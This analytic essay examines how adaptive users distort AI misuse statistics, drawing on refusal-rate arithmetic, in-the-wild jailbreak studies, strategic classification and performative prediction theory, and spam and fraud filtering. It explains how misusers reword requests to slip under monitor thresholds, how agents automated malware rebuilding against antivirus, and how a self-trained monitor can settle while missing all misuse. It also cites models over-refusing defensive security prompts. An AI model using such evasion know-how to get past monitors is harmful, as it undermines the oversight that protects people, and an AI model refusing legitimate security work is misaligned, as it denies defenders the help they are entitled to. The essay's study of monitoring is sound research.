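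When users move only part of a harmful task elsewhere, their remaining requests can also look more innocent. OpenAI can see a request for a video prompt, but the video itself, and perhaps the deception it serves, may exist only on other platforms. A reviewer without that context could label the request harmless, so even a careful estimate of the prevalence of harmful use may not count it.

### Retries can raise the refusal rate

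In the illustration, each person sent one request. Real users can try again, and every failed attempt adds another refusal. Suppose 10,000 people each have one harmful goal, every attempt has a 10% chance of success, and the model also refuses 1% of 990,000 harmless requests.

| | One attempt each | Up to three attempts each |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 10,000 | 27,100 |
| Harmful requests refused | 9,000 | 24,390 |
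| Share of harmful requests refused | 90% | 90% |
| Refusal rate across all traffic | 1.9% | 3.4% |
| People who get harmful help | 1,000 | 2,710 |

The overall refusal rate nearly doubles, even though the same 10,000 people want the same things and the model still refuses nine harmful requests in ten. So the increase doesn't mean that misuse has surged or that the model has become stricter. But the share of people who eventually succeed rises from 10% to 27%, which counts of single requests don't show.

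The table assumes that a second attempt is no more likely to work than the first. If people learn from a refusal, more of them succeed and each needs fewer attempts. Rewording therefore lowers the refusal rate while retrying raises it, so a company could see a flat rate when both are happening.

### What ban counts leave out

Bans can be even more sensitive to wording than flags, because companies often act on an account only after repeated signs of misuse. Suppose a company bans anyone who gets three flags, and each misuser sends three harmful requests in the same style. If the flags are independent, Llama Guard 3 would get 83% of the blunt users banned (0.94³) and 0.3% of the indirect ones (0.15³). When indirect users grow from 10% to 70% of misusers, the share of misusers who get banned falls from 75% to 25%. The number of bans drops by two-thirds, while flags drop by a quarter.

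Anthropic banned 37% fewer accounts in the first half of 2025 than in the second half of 2024. Any of the explanations above could account for the drop, as could a change in the rules or in how hard the company looked for violations. Wei and colleagues describe the same ambiguity in counts of hate-speech removals on social media.

The number of appeals gives a small clue. People appealed 36,000 times in the earlier period and, according to Anthropic, 35,000 times in the later one. If Anthropic had banned fewer people of every kind, appeals should also have fallen by about a third. The figures could mean that Anthropic banned fewer throwaway accounts whose owners never appeal, or that appealing became easier.

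More detail about the banned accounts doesn't remove the problem, as Anthropic's most thorough study of them shows. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and the company's investigators had found them. The study matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, and gave the account a risk score from 0 to 100 that combined the threat the user posed, how much the model had contributed, and the actual or possible damage.

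The study is good evidence of what some attackers do with Claude. Of the 832 accounts, 560 used it to develop malware and 54 used it for lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others inside a network). The accounts also used it for "defense evasion" in 84.4% of cases, but the catalogue uses that term for hiding from a victim's security tools, so the figure doesn't measure how many people evaded Claude's own safeguards.

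The trend is harder to interpret. The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues conclude that more attackers are using AI and that their activities are becoming riskier, but accept that better detection may have contributed to the rise. Anthropic's shorter account, *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), more cautiously calls the figures consistent with AI making attackers more dangerous.

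Both figures are shares of the accounts that Anthropic caught and then selected for the study. It chose these 832 accounts because it had enough detail to identify their techniques, and they are well under 0.1% of the accounts it banned in that period. If low-risk attackers got better at avoiding detection and about 60% fewer of them entered the study, the high-risk share would rise from 33% to 56% even if the number of high-risk attackers stayed the same. Better investigation of complicated attacks could have a similar effect, because more of those cases would then have enough detail to qualify.

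Guru and colleagues also point to changes in technique. Account discovery, in which an intruder looks for valid accounts inside a network, became 8.9% more common, while phishing fell by 8.6% and the category that includes writing malware fell by 12%. These changes support their reading better than the risk scores do, because they describe what people did, not how the company scored them. Still, one would also expect malware requests among caught accounts to fall if people who wanted malware had learned to ask without being caught.

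A repeat of the study would also be hard to compare with the original, because Anthropic is using the findings to extend its monitors to the techniques associated with high risk scores. If those monitors work, they will catch more high-risk accounts next year even if the number of attackers stays the same.

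## Do real users learn to reword refused requests?

The falling flag counts in the previous section depended on the assumption that people notice which requests fail and soften the next ones. Chat logs show that some people keep trying after a refusal. The evidence that their attempts get better is much weaker, and the largest study of jailbreaks in real conversations argues against an escalating arms race between users and safeguards.

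### The case against an arms race

*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) combines six public datasets containing 2,224,629 conversations. About 90% came from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, the two collections that Karne used to set monitor thresholds. Some of the rest came from events at the hacker conference DEF CON, where people tested models for weaknesses.

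Software scored the user's text and the model's text in each conversation for toxicity. A conversation counted as a successful jailbreak if both scored above 0.5 (36,288 conversations) and as an unsuccessful one if only the user's text did (73,941). The other 95% counted as normal.

Creo and colleagues then took a sample of 103,981 conversations and measured the complexity of users' messages in 12 ways, including length, variety of vocabulary and how much the text could be compressed. They compared groups using Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a random message from one group scores higher than a random message from the other, minus the chance that it scores lower. A delta of 0 means that neither group tends to score higher, and 1 or −1 means that the groups don't overlap. The average over 36 comparisons was 0.016. The largest difference was in length, at 0.20, which means that a message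 from a successful jailbreak was longer than one from a normal conversation only about 60% of the time.

To study changes over time, Creo and colleagues could use only WildChat, because the other datasets lack dates or cover short periods. The toxicity of users' messages hardly changed on average (−0.04), and their complexity hardly changed either (−0.025). The toxicity of the answers fell in June 2023 (−0.217) and stayed lower, apart from a small rise in the last month. The researchers attribute both the fall and the rise to model updates. They conclude that users are stuck at a certain level of complexity while the defences improve.

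If they are right, flag rates are more trustworthy than the previous section suggested, because a monitor should continue to catch the same share of harmful requests as long as their form doesn't change.

### Polite requests count as normal

The study's 0.5 toxicity threshold can hide rewording. Toxicity scores respond mainly to abusive or obscene language, so a polite request for help with a poison would probably count as a normal conversation. If a user gives up on a crude version of a request and sends a polite one, the new conversation is counted as normal, and the remaining jailbreaks are as toxic and as simple as before. The study would then show stability even though the user had adapted in the way that matters for monitoring.

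The same problem affects the answers. Calm, precise instructions for something dangerous can score low on toxicity, so less toxic answers aren't necessarily less harmful. Conversely, an obscene joke that the model went along with can count as a successful jailbreak, because the definition doesn't depend on what the user intended.

Complexity is also the wrong thing to look for, because a softer request doesn't have to be longer or more elaborate than a blunt one. So rewording could be common without changing any of the 12 measures.

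The average toxicity of all users' messages barely dropped, which is evidence against many abusive users having switched to polite wording. But the standard deviation around that average change was 0.18, so user toxicity sometimes moved nearly as much as the toxicity of answers did in June 2023. The average also can't be used to learn about people who were polite from the start.

The study's largest differences were between two DEF CON events held a year apart, with deltas of −0.45 for length and 0.39 for compressibility. Creo and colleagues take this as a sign that different kinds of users are much alike, since the gap within one community exceeded the gaps between communities. The gap could also have arisen because participants changed their approach during that year or because the organisers set different tasks.

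### The message after a refusal

A better test is to look at what people send next. Chatbots produce their answers partly at random, so the same model may refuse a request in one conversation and answer it in another. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, compared many near-identical requests that were treated differently in this way to estimate how the refusal itself affects the user. One request appeared word for word in ten conversations with a version of GPT-4, which refused nine times and answered once.

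With Koala-13b, an older open model, users were 21 percentage points less likely to send another message after a refusal than after an answer. The gap shrank to 3 points when Kireyev compared similar requests, because people who send risky requests tend to leave early whether the model refuses or answers.

Kireyev had enough data for 13 combinations of model and traffic, drawn from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. In seven of them, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue the conversation. The other six showed no clear effect.

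In one of those six, a group of WildChat conversations with GPT-3.5, the estimate was positive, at 8 points, but its margin of error included zero. Kireyev examined the messages sent by users in this group who continued after a refusal. Of these messages, 41% were empty, which made the model answer again, often with the content it had just refused. Of the rest, 78% repeated or escalated the refused request. Counting the empty messages as retries, about 87% of the follow-ups were further attempts to get the refused content.

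Jailbreak-style tactics appeared in 17.3% of the non-empty messages after a refusal and in 4.6% of those after an answer. This is about the strongest public evidence that people change their approach because a model refused, but people whose requests get refused may already be more likely to try a jailbreak, so the refusal may not explain the whole difference. Kireyev attributes the pattern to an unusually persistent set of users and doesn't treat it as typical.

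Much of this persistence was plain repetition. In the GPT-3.5 group, 455 of the 739 closely matched pairs of requests were almost identical, and some were copies of jailbreak prompts already in circulation. In the three largest WildChat groups, both requests came from the same internet address in 77% to 84% of the matched pairs with one refusal and one answer. So many people who were refused also got an answer to nearly the same request in a different conversation, although the pairs don't show which came first. The drop of 3 to 17 points therefore overstates how many people gave up, because someone who closes the chat and tries again in a new one counts as having left.

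Among requests in Kireyev's data with at least a slight sign of risk, one fixed version of GPT-4 Turbo refused 8.4% in November 2023 and 25.4% in March 2024. Because the model stayed the same, the rise almost certainly came from a change in the requests. Softer wording would have lowered the refusal rate instead. The rise could have come from retries or from an influx of people with riskier requests, and 93% of the conversations in this group came from addresses that appeared more than once.

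Nobody outside the companies can follow these users much further. LMSYS-Chat-1M has no dates or user identifiers. WildChat has dates and scrambled IP addresses, but it covers only one free website, and its users agreed to have their conversations published, which gives serious criminals a good reason to avoid it. No single public dataset records what people actually wanted, whether they eventually got it, and what they did across different accounts and services. So the share of people who get harmful help by rewording a refused request is unknown.

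### Habits that form with experience

Learning takes longer than one conversation, and the evidence here comes from ordinary use. In *Show or Tell?*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2025) studied 211,414 requests sent to WildChat between April 2023 and May 2024. They separated what people asked for from how they asked, then followed 2,092 long-term users, who had each started at least ten conversations over more than two weeks.

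People's first requests were mostly bare instructions. By the twentieth, the same users more often added background, such as the text they wanted the model to work on. Zhu and colleagues also found that the difference in form between a user's consecutive requests shrank steadily as the user gained experience. To check that this wasn't just because some users were more repetitive than others, they shuffled each user's requests into a random order 50 times. The real sequences converged more than the shuffled ones, and the gap widened with experience.

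This is solid evidence that people develop habits in how they ask. It doesn't show that refusals shaped those habits, because Zhu and colleagues looked only at the first message of each conversation and did not examine refusals. Still, if someone settles on a phrasing that happens to avoid refusals, their later requests may never trigger one. The logs would then contain no failed attempt showing when the user learned.

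Other studies show how people react to disappointing answers of any kind. In *MonitrLLM* (2026), participants reported on their own conversations with chatbots. Failed conversations averaged 6.11 user messages, compared with 3.12 for successful ones. Some people gave up instead. One wrote that they had "resorted to simple tasks that I knew chatgpt could do well." If people do the same after refusals, the refusal rate will fall because they have stopped making the kinds of requests that were refused.

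Retries can also be hard to recognise. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) treats requests that users repeat without explanation as a separate type of message, and in one of its examples the user added a single word to the original request. An analyst who counts such messages individually would record two attempts at one goal as two unrelated requests.

### Attackers who keep trying

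Companies see more than researchers do, and Anthropic says that some of its users adapt deliberately. Its September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 and describes sophisticated actors who "continuously test our safeguards" and try to get around its detection measures. Anthropic warns that these cases aren't typical misuse, since it chose the most notable and novel ones. They show that determined people adapt, but not how common such people are.

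In the most detailed example of adaptation in the cyber cases, a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware. If a product had, the agents rebuilt the malware and checked again, repeating this until nothing detected it. The group was evading antivirus software on victims' computers, so this isn't evidence of evading Claude's own refusals or monitors. It does show that AI agents can automate trial and error against a detector.

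In another case, criminals stole a key that gave one of their victims access to an AI model, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Counting misuse by account would wrongly attribute those requests to the victim.

Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, and notes that their safeguards greatly limit harmful cyber work. All of the cyber cases involved Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. The safeguards may well have deterred attackers. But attackers may also have chosen the other models because they were less restricted, in which case some of the misuse moved from one Anthropic model to another, or they may have used Fable without being detected.

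### How people take a refusal

People dislike refusals, which gives them a motive to reword or leave. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see two models' answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Ordinary answers won 36% of the time, compared with 16% for technical refusals, such as having no access to live data, and 8% for ethical refusals. Users were more forgiving when the prompt was clearly sensitive or the refusal was detailed and specific to the request.

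Pasch excluded conversations with more than one exchange, partly because follow-up messages might include jailbreak attempts. This makes the preferences easier to interpret, but it removes the messages that would show how users responded to refusals.

The wording of a refusal may affect users' reactions more than their motives do. In Zheng, Hu and colleagues' *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), 480 people each received a series of requests with an assigned motive, either harmless or malicious, and rated prepared answers. The motive had a negligible effect on their ratings overall. Partial answers, which gave general information without usable details and never openly refused, more than halved negative reactions compared with flat refusals.

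Partial answers also complicate the refusal rate, because a program that looks for refusal phrases would miss them. A company that switched from flat refusals to partial answers could see its refusal rate drop while it withheld just as much. Users might also retry less often if they don't realise that the model is withholding information. Zheng and colleagues didn't test whether users retry less, because each participant saw only one answer to each request. People told to imagine a malicious motive may also behave differently from people who have one.

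Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, surveyed 53 people about refusals in conversations about mental health, then interviewed six users and ten professionals. Some users came to accept the refusal. One user looking for support switched to Google's Gemini after ChatGPT refused, which is an example of displacement. Another preferred blunt refusals to gentle changes of subject because a blunt refusal makes "you understand something you said is tripping the system."

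That last remark describes the first step in learning to reword, and it comes from a person who used the chatbot for companionship and grief. Interviews with six users can't show how common these reactions are, but they do show that learning from refusals or moving to another service isn't a sign of bad intent.

### Legitimate users have reasons to reword

Security work gives the clearest example of harmless requests being refused, because defenders have to discuss the same malware and weaknesses as attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 prompts from student teams defending computer networks against professional attackers in a competition. The models refused 12.2% of these prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. The refusal rate was 34.3% for malware analysis and 43.8% for system hardening (making a computer's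 settings more secure).

The models refused 21.8% of the prompts that mentioned permission or the competition, compared with 11.6% of the others. When the researchers had a language model reword prompts from the first group without changing the technical task, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%.

These figures need some care because the models date from 2024 and the program that detected refusals counted too many, marking 50% of a checked sample as refusals where human reviewers marked 35%. Some of the improvement after rewording may also be luck, since in Kireyev's data a refused prompt sometimes gets an answer when the user sends it again unchanged. Campbell and colleagues did the rewording themselves, and their data contains only single exchanges, so it shows that the students would have had good reason to reword refused requests, but not whether they did.

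Even modest rewording by harmless users could have a large effect on a company's totals, because these users are so numerous. Suppose the company from the previous section, which receives 990,000 harmless requests a month, has a model that wrongly refuses 1% of them, or 9,900. If harmless users reworded their requests and cut their refusals by the same proportion as in the experiment, from 21.8% to 13.7%, the model would refuse about 6,220. That drop of roughly 3,680 a month is larger than the drop of about 3,040 in the earlier illustration, where people with harmful requests softened their wording.

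## What happens in theory when a monitor changes the behaviour it measures?

Chat logs show how people react to single refusals, but a company updates its monitor repeatedly and users can react to every version. Two areas of machine learning theory model this repeated exchange. Strategic classification covers people who change their input to get a better result from a classifier. Performative prediction is broader and covers any predictive model whose deployment changes the data it is meant to predict. In both, a monitor's statistics can stabilise while most misuse goes undetected.

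This worry is older than machine learning. In an account reposted as *goodharts law* (2018), the economist Charles Goodhart recalls that in the 1970s the statistical relationships behind monetary policy broke down most severely for the measures that policymakers had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he joked that any such regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, describes later evidence from several countries that targeted measures of money behaved differently from untargeted ones. Robert Lucas's critique of 1976 offers an explanation. People take the current policy into account when deciding what to do, so patterns observed under one policy may not hold under the next. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), Donald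 Campbell added that using a number to make decisions also tempts people to corrupt it and distorts the process it was supposed to track. Applied to a monitor, Goodhart's law implies that flags become a worse guide to misuse once they lead to bans. Lucas's critique implies that recall measured under the old monitor may not carry over to the new one. Campbell's law also applies to the company's staff, since a team judged by its flag count has a reason to make the monitor less sensitive.

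### A game with one threshold

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game between two players. "Jury" publishes a classifier, and "Contestant" looks at it and may change an input before Jury classifies it. Acceptance is worth +1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so turning a rejection into an acceptance gains 2. Contestant therefore changes the input only if Jury would otherwise reject it and the change needed for acceptance costs less than 2.

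Suppose a monitor scores each request from 0 to 1 and flags anything at 0.6 or above. Misusers' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the monitor flags 40% of them. Misusers then learn to reword their requests, which can lower a score by up to 0.2 before the request becomes too vague to be useful. Those who started between 0.6 and 0.8 now fall below the threshold, and the monitor flags only the 20% who started at 0.8 or above. Flags on misusers have halved, even though the same people are still seeking the same things.

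The company responds by lowering the threshold to 0.4. At first the monitor flags 60% of misusers, because it catches both those who had reworded to get just under 0.6 and those who scored between 0.4 and 0.6 without rewording. Then people who started between 0.4 and 0.6 reword to get below 0.4. People who started at 0.6 or above can't get that low, so the share of misusers flagged returns to its original 40%.

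The table adds 990,000 harmless users to a hypothetical 10,000 misusers, with one request per user. Of the harmless users, 1% score 0.6 or above, 8% score 0.4 or above, and none reword their requests.

| | Threshold | Misusers flagged | Harmless users flagged | Share of flags that are misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone reacts | 0.6 | 4,000 | 9,900 | 29% |
| After misusers reword | 0.6 | 2,000 | 9,900 | 17% |
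| Threshold just lowered | 0.4 | 6,000 | 79,200 | 7% |
| After misusers reword again | 0.4 | 4,000 | 79,200 | 5% |

The company ends up catching as many misusers as it did at the start, but it flags eight times as many harmless users. If harmless users can also lower their scores by 0.2, the 69,300 who score between 0.4 and 0.6 will avoid a flag by rewording their requests. Every count then returns to its value in the first row, so the statistics don't show that these users now have to reword.

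*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) calls this kind of effort the "social burden", meaning the average effort that deserving people must make to get the right result. The paper proves that, under broad assumptions about the effort that adapting takes, an institution can do better than it would with the classifier that is best when nobody adapts only by raising this burden. It also shows that the burden can fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups. With a monitor, the burden would fall mostly on people whose legitimate work looks like misuse, such as the student defenders in the previous section.

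Much depends on the 0.2, which represents how far people can move their scores before it stops being worthwhile. Hardt and colleagues tested this idea on 7,076 reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They assumed that spammers could easily add words but would lose money by removing a web link, because the spam may be pointless without it. A classifier that allowed for this difference was more accurate than a standard one, even when there was little gaming and its estimates of the difference were partly wrong. The reviews were real, but the researchers simulated the gaming with a formula. By the same reasoning, a monitor should score requests on what they ask for, because a misuser can't change that without giving up the goal. Karne's monitors relied heavily on how bluntly a request was worded, which is very easy to change.

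Most of this theory also assumes that people know the classifier exactly, as *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) points out. AI companies don't publish their thresholds, so some misusers would reword too little to avoid being flagged, and flags would probably fall by less than half at first. Hardt and colleagues doubt that secrecy is a lasting defence, because outsiders can often work out the rule from its results.

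### Data that depend on the monitor

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced a theory that replaces the individual players with a general rule for how the data change in response to a model.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning for a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| θ | Parameters | The monitor's settings, such as a threshold of 0.6 |
| z | Data point | One request together with its label, harmful or harmless |
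| D(θ) | Distribution map | The mix of requests that arrives once a monitor with settings θ is running |
| ℓ(z; θ) | Loss | The penalty for the monitor's error on request z |
| PR(θ) | Performative risk | The monitor's average loss on the requests that arrive because it is running |
| ε | Sensitivity | The most that the mix of requests can move when the settings change by one unit |
| γ | Strong convexity | How sharply, at a minimum, the loss curves upward around the best settings |
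| β | Smoothness | The most that a change in the requests can alter the slope of the loss |

The performative risk is

PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(z; θ) over requests z drawn from D(θ)

θ appears twice because the settings determine both how the monitor classifies requests and which requests it receives. In ordinary machine learning, D would be a fixed set of data.

A monitor is performatively optimal if no other settings have a lower performative risk. To find such a monitor, a company would have to know how people would respond to every alternative. A monitor is performatively stable if no other settings would do better on the requests that this monitor brings about. Stability is much easier to check, because the company only needs the data it already has. If the monitor is stable, retraining it on last month's traffic gives the settings it already uses, because those would have worked best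 on that traffic.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ / β

This means people's reactions must be weak compared with how firmly the data determine the best settings. Each round then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is 0.5, ten rounds shrink the distance to less than a thousandth of its starting value.

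If people react too strongly, retraining may never settle. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 1 whenever the model's setting is below one half and 0 whenever it is above, so with each retraining the setting alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Something similar could happen if a strict monitor drove misusers away, the company relaxed it because the traffic looked clean, and the misusers then came back.

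Perdomo and colleagues also simulated a bank that retrains a credit-scoring model while loan applicants adjust details such as their number of open credit lines. The model settled within a few rounds of retraining when applicants could adjust these details only slightly, but did not settle when they could adjust them a lot. The credit records were real, but a formula generated the applicants' reactions, so the simulation tests the mathematics and not how borrowers behave.

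Two of the theorem's assumptions fit AI monitors poorly. It needs a strongly convex loss, which large neural networks generally don't have, so it doesn't guarantee that retraining one will converge. It also assumes that the distribution map has no memory. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) explains that, under this assumption, deploying the same model again always produces the same data. But people on WildChat developed lasting habits in how they phrased requests, so a company that brought back last year's monitor probably wouldn't see the same traffic as last year.

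### Stable and wrong

A stable monitor can still miss a great deal of harm, though a company might take its stability as a sign that the contest with misusers is over. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data a stable model brings about can't show that a different model would have done better.

Perdomo and colleagues found a limit on how far apart stable and optimal models can be. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that this limit can be too loose to be useful, and that a stable model can even have the highest performative risk of any model. In the paper's example, the model has a single parameter θ, every data point z equals εθ, and the loss is −βθz + (γ/2)θ². Suppose θ ranges from −1 to 1, with β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.75. These values satisfy the condition for convergence.

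| Round | Setting θ | Loss on the data it brings about | Best setting for those data | Loss that this setting seems to promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | −0.25 | 0.75 | −0.28 |
| 2 | 0.75 | −0.14 | 0.56 | −0.16 |
| 3 | 0.56 | −0.08 | 0.42 | −0.09 |

Each retraining appears to offer a small improvement but makes the true result worse, because the data shift again after each deployment. The process converges to θ = 0, where the loss is 0, the worst value any setting in the range can produce. The example is artificial, and nothing shows that misusers react this way. But it does show that a monitor isn't necessarily working well just because retraining no longer changes it.

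A monitor can reach a bad stable point more directly if the company learns only from its own flags. Suppose reviewers in the threshold example check only flagged requests, and the company records all others as harmless. After the first round of rewording, every misuser the reviewers find scores 0.8 or above, and every flag between 0.6 and 0.8 is a false alarm, so retraining raises the threshold to 0.8. According to the company's records, this removes thousands of false alarms without missing any misusers.

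The remaining 20% of misusers then lower their scores to just under 0.8, and the monitor catches no misusers. In the next round reviewers find only false alarms, so retraining raises the threshold until the monitor flags nothing. The monitor is then stable and has no recorded errors, even though it misses every misuser.

This fits the definition of stability because the theory allows labels to depend on the model as well as inputs, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note. Real monitors are unlikely to deteriorate that far, since companies also learn about misuse from investigators and deliberate tests. Any source of labels that doesn't depend on the monitor can slow or stop the deterioration.

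A monitor can minimise performative risk without reducing misuse overall. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split this risk into two parts, one lowered by "learning" (making fewer errors on the current data) and the other by "steering" (changing the data so that errors become rarer). Driving misusers to a competitor is a form of steering, and it lowers performative risk as much as making them stop would, because the risk counts only the requests that still arrive.

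### Forecasts that come true

Companies could also judge their understanding of misuse by whether their forecasts come true. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that this test has a similar weakness. A forecast is calibrated if events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can always find predictions that are calibrated to within a small error, even when the predictions influence the outcome. Unlike the earlier convergence theorem, this proof doesn't require people to react weakly or smoothly.

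But calibrated forecasts can be nearly useless. In Perdomo's example, an event is one percentage point more likely than forecast if the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point less likely if the forecast is higher. A forecaster who switches at random between 50% and very slightly more is right on average, because the two errors cancel out. The event happens half the time, and the average squared error is about 0.25, the highest possible here. With a forecast of 0%, the event would have happened only 1% of the time, and the average squared error would have been 0.01.

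If the event were misuse of an account, the company could forecast it very accurately while half its accounts were misused, even though a different forecast would have led to almost no misuse. A forecast of 100% would also have an error of only 0.01, with 99% of accounts misused, so misuse can be predictable and still common. Perdomo's model lets forecasts change outcomes but not inputs, so it doesn't cover rewording. But it does show that accurate forecasts aren't evidence that a safeguard has little influence on behaviour, or that its influence is good.

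### A guardrail that settles down

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, argues that attacks on classifiers can be treated as performative prediction. Zhu and Han (2026), in *Performative Scenario Optimization*, apply the theory to jailbreaks. In their setup, software turns each prompt into a list of numbers, and a linear classifier serves as the guardrail, using those numbers to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones. Attackers change their prompts in response to the guardrail, Zhu and Han refit it to the new prompts, and the cycle repeats with a slowly growing sample.

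They prove that this process converges to a single solution, and in their simulation the malicious prompts shift before both the prompts and the guardrail stabilise. The proof assumes that each refit brings any two possible guardrails closer together, which tends to be true when the guardrail has only a weak effect on the prompts. The convergence is therefore partly built into the assumptions, as it was for Perdomo and colleagues.

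Zhu and Han don't report what share of malicious prompts the final guardrail blocks, so their results can't show whether the stable point is good. Their mathematical guarantee doesn't settle this either, because it limits the share of all prompts that the guardrail may misjudge. If 1% of prompts were malicious and the limit was 1%, a guardrail could miss every malicious prompt and still stay within the limit.

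The attacker's formula also seems to have a sign error. In the model, the attacker changes a prompt to increase the margin by which the guardrail classifies it correctly. Taken literally, the formula means that attackers rewrite malicious prompts to make them easier to block. If the simulation used the formula as printed, we can learn little from it about people who are trying to get past the guardrail.

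Even with the sign corrected, the simulated attackers would differ from real users. They know the guardrail exactly, and they all follow the same formula, which weighs the chance of success against a penalty for straying from the original prompt. Zhu and Han argue that their method doesn't depend on this formula, because a company could refit the guardrail to whatever prompts arrive. That is an advantage when nobody can describe attackers in advance. But each refit uses the true intent behind every sampled prompt, which a company would have to find out for itself because it wouldn't have a simulation to provide it.

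Real users can also leave for another service. The formula doesn't account for this, because every simulated attacker keeps sending prompts to the same guardrail.

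## What did spam filtering and fraud detection learn about measuring opponents who adapt?

Spammers and card thieves were adapting to classifiers long before anyone tried to evade a chatbot's monitor. The companies that fight them found that a classifier's decisions limit what they can measure. Some payment companies now deliberately let a few suspicious payments through to find out what their models get wrong.

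### Spam as a game

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modelled spam filtering as a game eleven years before Hardt and colleagues described Jury and Contestant. The filter was a naive Bayes classifier, then the standard choice for spam. It gives each word a weight based on how much more often the word appears in spam than in other mail, adds up the weights of the words in a message, and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. The spammer gains 20 points for each message that gets through and loses 1 point for each word added. Like Contestant, the spammer changes a message only if the filter would otherwise block it and the changes lose fewer points than getting through gains.

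Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. In the results below, blocking a legitimate message counts as ten times as bad as missing a spam message.

| | Spam missed | Legitimate mail blocked | All mail blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before spammers react | 94 | 2 | 389 |
| Spammers add words | 481 | 2 | 2 |
| Filter allows for added words | 93 | 0 | 388 |
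| Spammers substitute synonyms | 408 | 2 | 75 |
| Filter allows for synonyms | 164 | 1 | 318 |

When spammers add words to their messages, the number of spam messages blocked falls from 389 to 2, although the same 481 arrive. Anyone who measured spam by counting blocked messages would conclude that it had almost disappeared. Counting blocked legitimate messages wouldn't reveal the evasion either, because ordinary senders haven't changed anything.

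The improved filter recovers by estimating, for each message that looks innocent, how likely it is that a spammer disguised a more obvious spam message. This works well against added words and less well against synonyms. But the test used real emails with simulated spammers, and the filter was given exact information about the changes they could make and the penalty for each. The simulated spammers also had exact knowledge of the filter. Lowd and Meek call that unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning*, though they found efficient ways for an attacker to learn enough about simple filters like this one to evade them.

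The improved filter also has a weakness that the table doesn't show. It assumes that no spammer would send an obvious message when a simple disguise would get it past the old filter. It therefore treats such a message as legitimate and lets undisguised spam through. Real opponents aren't that uniform. *Statistical Fraud Detection* (Bolton and Hand, 2002) points out that new criminals keep entering the field without knowing which methods have already failed, so companies need to keep older detection tools running alongside the new ones. A company that retrains a monitor on softened requests should likewise check that it still catches blunt ones.

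Dalvi and colleagues also let the spammer and the filter keep adapting to each other, and the filter's performance kept alternating between two values. The spammer adds words that the current filter counts as signs of legitimate mail. Once those words are common in spam, the retrained filter stops counting them that way. The spammer then drops them, and the next filter counts them as signs of legitimate mail again. A comparison of two successive versions would show a clear gain or a clear loss, and the next round would reverse it.

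### Changes that nobody planned

In a real inbox, spam also changes for reasons unrelated to the filter. *"In vivo" spam filtering* (Fawcett, 2003) reports that the spam share of one person's mail varied from 32% to 90% within a month. If a filter caught 80% of spam and wrongly flagged 1% of legitimate mail, the share of mail it flagged each day would have ranged from about 26% to 72% without any spammer learning to evade it.

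The subjects of spam also change. In April 2003, spammers advertised playing cards showing "Iraq's Most Wanted" so heavily that the *New York Times* covered the campaign. The campaign soon faded, and most of the words specific to it no longer helped identify spam. A filter that relied on those words would then have flagged fewer messages simply because the campaign was over.

Fawcett argues that these swings make it hard to tell which of two filters is better. Deleting an important email usually does far more harm than letting an advertisement through, but how much more depends on the user. Researchers had tried treating it as equally bad, ten times as bad and a hundred times as bad. Fawcett used a scale from 0 to 1 that combines the spam share with the relative harm of the two errors. When deleting an important email counted as ten times as bad, that single month of mail ranged from 0.04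 to 0.47 on the scale, so the best filter one week might not be the best the next.

Recipients see the spam that a filter misses, which is a great advantage for measurement. Filtering companies also set up "spam traps", addresses that exist only to attract spam. Anything that arrives there is spam, so the company gets examples that don't depend on its own detection. Traps can show that spammers have changed their methods, but not what share of ordinary mail is spam.

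### Labels that arrive late

Payment companies also learn from victims about frauds they missed, but more slowly. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes a typical system. A model scores authorised payments, and investigators ask the holders of the riskiest cards whether they made the payments. The company learns of other frauds when cardholders notice and dispute them. If nobody disputes a payment within a set period, such as a month, the company records it as genuine.

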